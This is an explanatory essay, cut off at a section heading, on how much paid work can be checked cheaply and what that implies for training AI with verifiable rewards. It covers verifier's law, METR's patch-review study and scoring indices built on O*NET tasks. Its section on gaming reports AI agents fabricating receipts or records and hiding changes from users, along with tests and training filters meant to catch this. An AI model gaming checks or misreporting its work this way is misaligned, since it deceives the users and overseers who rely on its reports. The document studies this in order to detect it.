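# How much economically valuable work can be checked cheaply

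## What cheap checking means and why it matters for AI

Checking whether work was done well costs more for some kinds of paid work than for others. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a leading method of training AI models works best where a computer can judge the result, and because a firm that gives a job to a model still has to decide whether to accept the model's work. Forecasts of how much work AI will take over, and how soon, therefore depend partly on the share of paid work that people or machines can check cheaply.

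Tasks differ in how much it costs to check that they were done well. A bookkeeper's reconciliation of a company's ledger, which matches each entry to a bank statement and a receipt and explains any difference, is near the low end of the range. An investment banker's advice to a client on whether to merge with a competitor is near the high end.

To check the ledger, a colleague or a short program compares the totals, samples some entries and looks for unexplained differences. This takes minutes, and two accountants would nearly always reach the same verdict. Accounts also contain a lot of redundancy. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash flow statement must match the change in cash on the balance sheet, so an error in one place tends to show up in another. Merger advice has no such redundancy. The client can pay for an opinion from a second bank, which may disagree with the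 first. Or the client can wait five years and see how the combined company does, but nobody will see how the two companies would have done apart.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples from across this range. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, because the checker has to do the sum again. Sometimes checking takes far longer than the work. A diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

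### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries a task many times and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a piece of software. The model writes a batch of fixes, and a checker scores each one. The training program then makes small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that fixes like the high-scoring ones become more likely and fixes like the low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this with other problems, often many thousands of times.

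In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people's comparisons of answers, which developers usually use to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer, and is often 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, compares the difficulties of the two. People's preferences are noisy and differ from person to person, so the trainer has to estimate what people want. An automatic check removes most of that noise, and the hard part is finding any attempt that passes.

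Group relative policy optimization, the method behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average of its batch. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. (The full method also divides by the spread of the scores.) If all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *T1* (2026), a report on training AI agents to work through a computer's command line, describes this problem. Many tasks were too hard to finish, and an agent that met half of a task's requirements scored zero, the same as one that met none. The remedy was to check each requirement separately and reward the number met.

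Building the check also costs money. *UI-Mate* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires at minimum that a training task's check return 0 on the computer's starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the job is complete. A poor check can meet that condition. For example, a script that looks only for a file with the right name will return 0 before the file exists and 1 afterwards, whatever the file contains. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that tests whether the check captures the instruction. It automates both stages because writing such tasks by hand is expensive.

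Cheap checks are also valuable after training, because they let a user generate many answers and keep one that passes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the case of a perfect checker. If a single attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is about 1 − e^(−pk). With p at 5% and 60 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Without the checker, the user has 60 answers, of which perhaps three are right, and no way to tell which. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham uses a model of search to reach a similar result, that having more ideas is worth more when each one costs less to test.

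### Verifier's law and Karpathy's prediction

Wei concludes from these observations that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this verifier's law and breaks "easy to verify" into five properties.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
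5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse, where a pass/fail check can only sort them into two piles.

Ledger reconciliation has the first four, and a count of correctly matched entries provides the fifth. Merger advice has none of them to any useful degree. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Any proposed packing is quick to test, and a packing with a smaller outer hexagon is better. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

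The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-verify benchmarks, and we can't use it to tell how much slower progress on them would have been. The law also doesn't specify how to measure how verifiable a task is, so its claim of proportionality is imprecise. It predicts only that AI will solve tasks that are solvable and easy to verify, and makes no prediction about other tasks.

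In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, asks what a forecaster in the 1980s should have looked at to predict the effect of computers on employment. His answer is specifiability, meaning whether someone could write the task down as a fixed procedure. Typing and bookkeeping could be written down this way. With AI, he argues, the most predictive feature is verifiability, because developers no longer write the procedure. They state an objective and let training search for a program that meets it. This requires a task that a model can restart and attempt many times, with an automatic score for each attempt. Where that is impossible, Karpathy expects progress to lag and to depend on imitation of human examples or on skills carrying over from other tasks.

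Bookkeeping is on Karpathy's list for the 1980s, and reconciling a ledger is easy to verify today, so the same work can follow a fixed procedure and be easy to check. Other work is easy to check even though nobody can write down a procedure for doing it reliably. For example, a proof-checking program can judge a mathematical proof, but no known procedure reliably finds one. Neither Wei nor Karpathy tests his claim on a list of occupations. Their essays give a reason to expect the checkable share of work to be informative about AI, but they don't establish it as a ceiling on what AI can do, since skills sometimes carry over to other work.

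### Training, accepting and catching rare faults

Whether work can be checked depends on what the check is for. A check used in training has to run automatically and at very low cost, because the model makes so many attempts. Random scoring mistakes do limited harm, since they tend to average out over those attempts. A person deciding whether to accept one piece of work can spend an hour checking it, but the verdict has to match what the buyer wants. Someone looking for rare serious faults, such as a security hole or a fraudulent payment, needs a check that seldom misses a bad output, even if nearly all outputs are good.

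Software repairs show that a check can be good enough for one use but not for another. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that automatically decide whether a proposed change, or patch, fixes the problem. Such tests are close to ideal for producing training scores, but passing them does not mean a patch is fit to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

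That "half" is already adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The finding is limited because the models had one attempt and no feedback, which a human contributor would normally get, and because the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The gap may well be a different size for current models, but the maintainers would still be judging patches by different standards from those in the tests.

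Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. In METR's small sample, tests rejected valid patches on only one problem out of 27.

Rare faults need a different kind of check. Suppose one patch in a thousand opens a security hole. A maintainer who never looks for holes will still be right about security 99.9% of the time, so a high rate of correct verdicts doesn't show that they can catch one. A short clean record doesn't help much either. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below one in a thousand, a project would need to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen patches closely enough to reveal a hole, and find none (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05). The difficulty of detecting rare faults also affects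 one of Wei's examples, that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the pages load and the photos appear, but not whether a stranger can read private messages.

### The checking-cost ratio

The basic measure is the checking-cost ratio, which is the cost of judging an output to a stated reliability divided by the cost of producing it. A sudoku has a ratio near zero, the 900-digit sum has a ratio near one, and the diet has a ratio in the thousands or more. The ratio depends heavily on the reliability required. A glance at a tax return and a full audit are both checks, but the audit may cost a hundred times as much.

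Researchers use very different thresholds for calling a task "cheap to verify". Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, counts verification as cheap when it costs less than solving the problem, while Wei wants a verdict in seconds. A report that takes eight hours to write and four to check meets Yang's threshold but not Wei's. A "checkable task" is one whose output someone can judge cheaply, soon and with little disagreement, so the term has no fixed meaning until the user states a threshold.

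The ratio of checking time to working time can change greatly depending on how we count the time spent preparing a check. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of tests makes each later check trivial. Suppose a repair takes four hours, writing a test suite takes 20 hours, and each run takes a minute. If we use the suite to check a single repair, the ratio is about 5. If we use it to check a thousand attempts at the same repair, each attempt requires 1.2 minutes of preparation and one minute of running, and the ratio falls below 0.01. A developer training a model makes thousands of attempts and can spread the preparation time across them, but a firm that needs one repair cannot.

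The other choice is whether to compare checking time with the time a person would need to do the work or the time a model needs. A half-hour review takes an eighth as long as a repair that would take a person four hours. If a model writes the repair in two minutes, the same review takes fifteen times as long as the repair. Human production time is the steadier basis for comparing occupations, though the gap between what AI can produce and what people can verify also matters. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* introduces an economic model of that gap by Catalini and co-authors. METR collected both numbers needed for the human ratio by asking its maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves.

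### Agreement, delay and gaming

Besides a low ratio, cheap checking requires that qualified judges agree, because a quick check can be worthless. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI, offers a rule of thumb for whether a problem is well specified: if two experts each wrote a checking program from the problem description, any solution that passed one program should pass the other. The maintainers accepted 68% of previously merged patches, which suggests that code review falls well short of this standard, although they were working without some of their usual tools. Judges who agree can still be wrong, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

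The delay before work can be checked is separate from the cost of checking it. A forecast of next year's sales takes a minute to check, but only after the year ends. In training, this delay limits how many rounds of feedback a model can get. If each verdict takes two years, the model gets five rounds in a decade, however little each check costs.

The last condition is resistance to gaming, which means that a bad output can't pass the check. An agent whose reward depends on the ledger balancing can post an unexplained difference to "miscellaneous" or fabricate a missing receipt. *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* (Neely, 2026) describes a test for such gaming, taken from the newsletter *The Neuron*. The tester deletes one receipt from a folder of expenses, keeps a copy of the folder out of the agent's reach, and tells the agent to match every line to a receipt, alter no record and report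 anything missing. The agent passes if it names the missing receipt, and fails if it produces a new receipt, edits a total or leaves a change out of its summary. According to Neely, OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

Reinforcement learning makes gaming worse because it strengthens whatever scores well, including tricks. Developers try to find the tricks before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving an agent a list of known ways to cheat, having it try them on the training checks, and discarding every task it managed to cheat on.

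Human judges can be gamed too. Cunningham describes a reader who cares about quality q but sees only a signal s = q + p, where p is polish. As long as careful people tend to produce both, s is a good guide to q. When an AI model lets anyone add polish with almost no effort, everyone's p is high and the reader can infer much less about q from s.

The table applies all of these conditions to four tasks. Every number in it is invented for illustration.

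| Task and standard | Time to produce | Time to check | Ratio | Two judges agree | Verdict arrives | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile a month's ledger; every entry matches a record | 5 hours | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 98% | Same day | High, if the checker holds separate copies of the records |
| Fix a software bug; a maintainer would merge the patch | 4 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 | 70% | Same day | Medium |
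| Design a logo; it looks good | 20 hours | 6 minutes | 0.005 | 55% | Same day | Low, since novelty and gloss win votes |
| Advise on a merger; the client is better off | 400 hours | 200 hours for a second opinion | 0.5 | 60% | Weeks for the opinion, years for the result | Low, since a confident report can persuade |

If the threshold is a ratio of at most 0.1, agreement of at least 90%, a verdict within a day and high resistance to gaming, only the ledger passes. The logo has by far the lowest ratio but fails on agreement. The bug fix fails on both ratio and agreement, but it would pass a looser threshold of 0.3 and 70% that also allowed medium resistance to gaming. Changing its standard from "a maintainer would merge it" to "it passes the existing tests" would bring its ratio close to zero and its agreement close to 100%, but would introduce the gap that METR found between the two standards.

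Even the ledger passes only by the standard in the table. If the aim is to catch an employee who pays a fictitious supplier, the entries may all match the invoices, because the employee provided those invoices. The checker then has to confirm that the suppliers exist and delivered something. If that took ten hours, the ratio would be 2.

### Why some tasks are hard to check

Tasks fail the threshold for unrelated reasons, but the label "hard to verify" groups them together. The reasons matter for forecasting because they call for different remedies, some much easier to supply than others.

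Some checks are expensive only because they take a lot of labour. The facts exist, and competent people would agree on them. Examples include checking every claim in a long essay and, from Cunningham, checking whether a program meets its specification. More money or a cheaper judge solves the problem, so AI may be able to take on these tasks sooner than other hard cases. Cunningham expects AI models to supply the cheaper judge by working through checklists: whether a tax return satisfies each of the tax authority's rules, whether the citations in a legal memo are accurate, whether an insurance claim answers every relevant question. A checklist can miss problems it doesn't list, so a memo with accurate citations can still give bad advice.

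Other checks are slow. The effects of a diet or a corporate strategy take months or years to appear, and spending more does little to speed this up. Past cases with known outcomes can help. Developers can train a model to forecast using past events, as long as the outcomes weren't already in its training data. No such cases exist for a strategy that no company has tried.

In a disputed check, judges look at the same work and disagree about it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* separates disagreement that more context would resolve from disagreement that would remain. Two accountants, for example, may differ over whether a dinner was a business expense until somebody tells them who was at the table. The paper calls such tasks "ideally verifiable" because a checker with the right context can settle them efficiently, even if finding the answer was hard. It classes a task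 as unverifiable if the disagreement would remain however much context the judges had.

Taste belongs at that far end, although Cunningham lists whether an image looks good and whether a joke is funny among the things that are *cheap* to verify. He is right for a single viewer, who needs only one look, but checking is harder when the standard is meant to hold for more than one person. A designer who works for one client can treat the client's verdict as final, which makes the check fast and nearly free. A developer who trains a model on many people's verdicts gets an average of tastes that may suit nobody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that human feedback is still the usual tool for such work because no external check exists.

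Safety can also limit how work is checked. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish avoids that risk, but the results may mislead. For some work, developers can move gradually from safe feedback to direct feedback. For example, they could train a model to make money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, then by running a company. According to the note, research on keeping very powerful AI under control can't proceed this way, because if a method failed its direct test, the result would be a catastrophe.

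*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate, either because nobody has defined the goal or because the goal is clear but it is hard to confirm that it has been met. "Improve the onboarding process" is fuzzy for the first reason, and a better check will not help until somebody decides what counts as an improvement.

A task can also look uncheckable because the available attempts are so bad. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper, with each attempt scored against 14 requirements. Judged pass/fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when success seemed to arrive all at once, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so far from correct that checking them would have revealed almost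 no differences, so an observer in 2023 might have judged the task unsuitable for verifiable rewards. This is a single coding task, so it is weak evidence about matters of taste or strategy, but it shows that a judgement about checkability can become outdated even if the task doesn't change.

Real tasks often combine several of these difficulties. The merger advice is expensive to review, its results take a long time to appear, and people disagree about it in the meantime. Solving one of these problems would leave the other two.

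### The list of tasks that most estimates use

Moving from four tasks to a whole economy requires a list of what people do at work, and most estimates take theirs from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET describes each piece of work within an occupation in a sentence called a task statement. One for survey researchers begins "Prepare and present summaries and analyses of survey data". The *Task Statements* file in release 30.0 has 18,797 such rows, each marked with details such as whether the task is core to the occupation. Occupational analysts first filled the database, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, and surveys of workers and occupation experts now update it. O\*NET uses experts where workers are few or hard to reach, and has relied on them more as survey response rates have fallen.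 Respondents rate matters such as how often workers do a task and how important it is, and the *Task Ratings* file gives the sample size and margin of error for each rating. They don't rate how hard the result is to check, so an estimator has to add that score using only the task statements, which can be very broad. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* gives the example of "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", a task listed for computer research scientists. That could describe an afternoon spent fixing a bug, which a test suite can check in a minute, or a decade of work on a new kind of processor.

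## Scoring tasks by how well AI could be trained on them

The largest sets of ratings that researchers have added to O\*NET's tasks measure how well AI could learn or speed up each task, which is slightly different from checkability. Economists began producing these ratings several years before ChatGPT. Recently, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rated nearly every task in O\*NET by how well reinforcement learning (RL) would work on it, producing the RL Feasibility Index.

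Trainable tasks and checkable tasks overlap, because a model needs some kind of score to learn from, but some tasks are only one or the other. Developers can train a model to design logos using many people's votes, even though two designers may disagree about which logo is good. Anyone can check whether a plate is clean, but washing it requires a body, so the index gives dishwashers a score of zero.

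### Suitability for machine learning

*What Can Machine Learning Do?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2017) introduces a 21-item rubric, published that year by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, for judging whether a task suits machine learning. One criterion is that the task gives "clear feedback with clearly definable goals and metrics" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). Brynjolfsson and Mitchell added that machine learning works well when people can describe the goal, even if they can't define the best way to reach it. Karpathy later made a very similar argument about verifiability.

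In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) extended the rubric to 23 statements and applied it to all of O\*NET. Raters marked each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with 5 meaning most suitable. They rated 2,069 "detailed work activities", which are general descriptions shared by many occupations, and each of 18,156 tasks took its score from the activities linked to it. This saved a lot of rating, but two quite different tasks could get the same score because O\*NET lists them under the same activity.

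According to *How Will Machine Learning Transform Labor Market* by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe, the rubric came from interviews with leading machine learning researchers, and a team at MIT tried it on a representative set of tasks. The rating then moved to CrowdFlower, a website where members of the public do small online jobs for pay. A research brief by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reports that seven people scored each activity. Later rounds used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar service, with stricter quality control.

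Feedback and measurable goals made up only a small part of the score. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026), which compares seven measures of AI's effect on occupations, describes the other factors, including whether a machine can read the task's outputs, how routine the task is, whether data exist and how much is at stake if the output is wrong. All 23 statements had equal weight, so if raters moved from 1 to 5 on a single statement about measurement, the task's score would rise by only 4/23, or 0.17 points.

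The scores for whole occupations were very close together. The average was 3.47, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 0.11. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, below animal scientists and archeologists. Concierges and mechanical drafters tied for the highest score, 3.90, with morticians just behind. When Steele and Cruz recalculated the scores from the underlying ratings, they got almost the same spread.

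Averaging explains much of this. O\*NET has about 20 tasks per occupation, and the standard deviation across tasks was 0.31. Assigning tasks to occupations at random would give occupation averages with a standard deviation of about 0.07 (0.31 divided by the square root of 20). The actual figure was 0.11, so chance alone would produce roughly 40% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) between occupations. The task scores are therefore more informative than the ranking of occupations, and a gap of 0.05 between two occupations means very little.

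Steele and Cruz describe a study of US job postings from 2010 to 2018, by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, that gives some evidence of how well the scores predicted events. A rival measure by Felten and co-authors, which used ratings of human abilities instead of tasks, predicted growth in firms' AI-related postings somewhat better than the 2018 scores did. This tests where firms hired people to work with AI, so it is only indirect evidence about which tasks AI could learn.

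Brynjolfsson and his co-authors recognized that measurability was separate from suitability. They expected machines to take over the most measurable tasks first, leaving workers with jobs in which performance is harder to judge. *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* (Brynjolfsson, 2020), a set of workshop slides, selected tasks that were both in the top tenth for suitability and above 4 for measurability, and put the wages paid for them at $713 billion. The measurability condition would have been redundant if every suitable task were also easy to measure.

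### The standard exposure measure

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, made the 2018 rubric look dated. For example, it assumed that high-stakes tasks were poor candidates for machine learning, which Steele and Cruz note contradicts more recent measures. The rubric's main successor is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Rock had also worked on the 2018 scores. Researchers use *GPTs are GPTs* so widely that it serves as the standard measure of AI exposure.

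The test is whether an LLM could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. In the most widely used version, called β, a task scores 1 if an LLM could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Drafting a routine letter would probably score 1. Answering questions from a company's private files might score 0.5, because the model would need software to search them. Repairing a boiler would score 0. By this measure, about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

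β contains no information on the cost of checking. If a model could draft merger advice in half the usual time, the task would be fully exposed, even if confirming that the advice was equally good took a second bank several weeks. The condition about quality assumes that somebody can tell.

Eloundou and her co-authors rated tasks themselves, along with people experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, and also had an early version of GPT-4 rate them. The human and GPT-4 ratings agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but the correlation between them was only 0.22, where 1 means that the ratings move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement was high despite the low correlation because most tasks were not directly exposed, and raters who usually answer "no" will usually agree. If two raters each marked 15% of tasks as exposed entirely at random,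 they would agree on 74.5% of them. Even GPT-4's own ratings had a correlation of only 0.61 between two versions of its instructions.

The problem persists with newer models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study by Yin and colleagues, who applied the same rubric using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on between 57% and 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. Changing the model could therefore more than triple an estimate of the exposed share of work based on these scores.

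Another approach replaces judgement with records of what people use AI for. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the O\*NET programme, covers 19 studies, several of which match conversations with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot to O\*NET. Usage is strong evidence that somebody finds AI helpful for a task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks with no recorded use. Steele and Cruz found that about 85% of tasks had no Claude queries linked to them in the week they studied. People may avoid AI for a task because it performs badly, because they can't check the result, or because nobody has tried.

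### How the RL Feasibility Index works

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built an index to measure what AI could learn next. It rates how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each task, a digital setting where a model can attempt the task many times and get a score. They released the first version in May 2026, with ratings by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A revised version uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, and some of its results are different.

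The list has 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. The language model receives each task with its occupation and the full rubric. The occupation matters because the same words can describe different work. To "prepare reports", a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer weighs evidence and the views of interested parties.

The model first decides whether the task requires substantial physical work. If it does, the task scores zero and the process ends. This step removed 40.7% of tasks in the first version and 43.9% in the revision. For each remaining task, the model describes the output, the tools and the main obstacle to checking, and predicts which dimension will score lowest. It then rates the task on eight dimensions from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each number.

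The table scores two tasks from the first section, the monthly ledger reconciliation and the logo. The scores are invented, but the dimensions and formula come from the index.

| Dimension | What a 10 means | Ledger | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can check the output with certainty | 9 | 3 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting digitally at trivial cost | 9 | 6 |
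| Observability | All the relevant information is digital and structured | 8 | 6 |
| Task variability | Every instance has the same structure | 7 | 3 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 7 | 6 |
| Feedback | The model gets an immediate signal on each step | 8 | 4 |
| Tool access | Software can do the work without a graphical interface | 8 | 8 |
| Output tangibility | The work leaves a complete product to inspect | 9 | 9 |
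| Average | | 8.125 | 5.625 |
| Index | | 79.2 | 51.4 |

To get the index, take the average of the eight scores, subtract 1, divide by 9 and multiply by 100:

Index = (average − 1) / 9 × 100

For the ledger this is (8.125 − 1) / 9 × 100 = 79.2. A task with eight 1s would score 0, and one with eight 10s would score 100.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by how important O\*NET's respondents rated each task. Suppose a bookkeeper had only two tasks, the reconciliation with an importance of 4 and carrying boxes of records to a storeroom with an importance of 2. Carrying boxes fails the gate and scores 0, so the occupation would score (4 × 79.2 + 2 × 0) / 6, or 52.8. In practice the importance ratings barely matter, since occupation scores with and without them had a correlation of 0.999 in the first version.

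### Which tasks and occupations score high

Among tasks that passed the gate in the first version, verification averaged 4.5 out of 10, with a median of 4 and a 75th percentile of 6. Only task variability (3.7) and decision depth (4.4) had lower averages. Output tangibility had the highest average, at 6.4, followed by tool access at 6.1. In the revision, verification and task variability are the two lowest dimensions. According to these models, the typical digital task leaves a product that someone can inspect, but its quality can't be reliably checked automatically.

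Data entry keyers have the highest occupation score in the revision, at 76.1. Proofreaders, payroll clerks, order clerks and statistical assistants come next, and tax preparers and insurance claims clerks are also in the top ten. Forty-seven occupations tie for last at zero because the model classed all their tasks as physical. They include dishwashers, stonemasons and histology technicians, who prepare tissue samples for examination. Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any broad group (56.1), and construction has the lowest (7.6).

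Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched the scores to 94.5 million job records from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles. The average score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. The average also peaks at mid-level seniority and is lowest among executives. People with online professional profiles probably do more office work than the average worker, so the figures for low-paid jobs may be too high.

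The peak among upper-middle earners doesn't show that higher pay itself goes with trainability. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared occupations using pay and seniority together, the revised scores had no statistically clear relationship with pay, in either the 2025 records or those from just before ChatGPT. In the first version, the same kind of analysis found a strong positive relationship in the pre-ChatGPT records. Because the result depends on which model did the scoring, it is a poor basis for predicting whose wages AI will affect.

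### Comparison with the exposure measure

In the first version, the index had a correlation of 0.88 with β across occupations, but the correlation fell to 0.15 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that had passed the gate.

The gate can produce most of the agreement by itself. About 59% of tasks passed it, with an average score of 45.5, and the rest scored zero. If a second index had the same distribution and agreed with the first on which tasks were physical, but its remaining scores were assigned at random, the two would still have a correlation of about 0.75 across all tasks, because the gap between zero and 45.5 accounts for three quarters of the variance. Two indices can therefore correlate highly over the whole list with almost no agreement about digital work, where the choice of measure matters most.

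The figure of 0.15 also has a weakness. With physical tasks excluded, some manual occupations have only one or two tasks left, which makes their scores noisy. A stone cutter's score, for example, might depend on a single paperwork task. Noise pushes correlations towards zero, so the true agreement about digital work may be somewhat higher.

Some of the disagreements make sense. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists score high on exposure but low on the index. An LLM can help a chief executive draft and summarise, but simulating a company or scoring a strategy is hard. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on exposure but high on the index. Little of their work is writing, but instruments record what happens and developers can simulate the setting.

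However, training a model to do those operators' work is far from enough to show that it can be trusted. A simulator can score the model on thousands of ordinary shifts, but the owner of a power plant also needs to know how it would behave in a rare emergency.

### The job-postings test

If the index identifies work that AI is learning to do, employers might already be hiring fewer people for it. The first version of the paper tested this using monthly job openings in 867 occupations over 51 months. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared how openings changed in higher- and lower-scoring occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They allowed for permanent differences between occupations and for anything that affected a whole broad occupational group in a given month, so in effect they compared occupations within the same group, such as payroll clerks with other office workers.

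Openings fell by 2.9% for each standard deviation of the index (about 15 points). The p-value was 0.085, so if the index had no relationship with openings, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 8.5% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so the result is weak evidence even before considering other explanations.

The test's start date is a larger problem than its p-value. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable starting point for measuring the effects of chatbots, but training on verifiable rewards became prominent later, with models such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. A fall in job openings during 2023 would therefore count in favour of the index, even though this kind of training could hardly have caused it. Starting in 2025 would test the claim more directly but leave fewer months of data.

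Remote work is another possible explanation. Steele and Cruz cite a study of job postings in four countries, in which Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained falling entry-level employment better than generative AI did. In that study, whether a job can be done remotely and whether generative AI can do it had a correlation of 0.7. The index gives zero to physical tasks, so it probably overlaps with remote work too. The comparison within broad groups removes part of this overlap, but clerks and managers in the same group can still differ in how much they work from home.

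### How far to trust the index

The equal weights are the most serious problem with using the index to measure checkability. Each dimension contributes one eighth of the average, so moving verification from 1 to 10 adds only 12.5 points. A task that nobody could verify would still score 87.5, well above the top occupation, if it had the maximum score on every other dimension. The logo task in the table scores 51.4, which is above the average for digital tasks, despite a 3 for verification. Much of its score comes from tool access and output tangibility. Without those two dimensions it would score 40.7.

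Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than one that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. This is plausible, but it is a reason not to average the two scores. If training requires both verifiability and simulability, a task that scores 10 and 1 should rank far below one that scores 5 and 5, but averaging ranks it slightly above. Multiplying the scores or using the lower one would fit their reasoning better. They also call simulability a prerequisite and describe training without it as impractical.

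Their statistical defence is stronger. The eight dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and in the first version a single common factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the scores. For most tasks, changing the weights would therefore not change the ranking very much. The main exception is tool access, which is only weakly related to the other seven, so it can raise the score of a task that is hard to check, as it does for the logo. The common factor may partly result from the method. One model rates all eight dimensions in one response, after forming an overall view of the task, and a good general impression could raise every score.

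The scores are partly a forecast, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink prompt the model to consider methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years, including progress in using AI models as judges. They also tell it that RL can work on subjective tasks if someone can break them down into verifiable criteria. An average verification score of 4.5 therefore includes some expected improvement, and the figure for today's methods would presumably be lower. Adding an allowance for better AI judges to these scores would count the same progress twice.

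In the revision, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked whether other models would give similar scores. Across occupations, Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and almost the same correlation with those of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Across single tasks, the correlations between the three models were between 0.87 and 0.90. This agreement is much higher than Yin and colleagues found for the exposure rubric, though the gate raises it here too, since the models agreed on the gate for about 94% of tasks. The level of the scores varied more between models. GLM-5.3 gave occupations an average of 33.1, against 29.0 for Gemini. This difference matters little for ranking occupations, but it could move many tasks across a cut-off if one were used to calculate a share of work.

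Agreement between models also can't show that they are right, since models with similar training may share mistaken ideas about what a payroll clerk does. The abstract of the first version said the authors had validated the index against cases where companies had deployed AI, but that version's limitations section left comparison with human experts and actual adoption to future work. Chosen cases can show that high scores are plausible, but not how often they are wrong. The revised abstract no longer includes the validation claim.

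The verification score is more useful than the whole index for estimating how much work can be checked, and it can be used task by task because the task-level data are public. But the score combines several things that the first section kept separate. A score of 1 means that the task needs rare experts, that they disagree and that there is no product to inspect. A task with a clear product and experts who agree but charge a thousand dollars an hour has no obvious place on the scale. The model doesn't estimate how long a check would take or what it would cost, so the score can't be used to calculate a checking-cost ratio.

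## Sorting tasks by whether success can be measured

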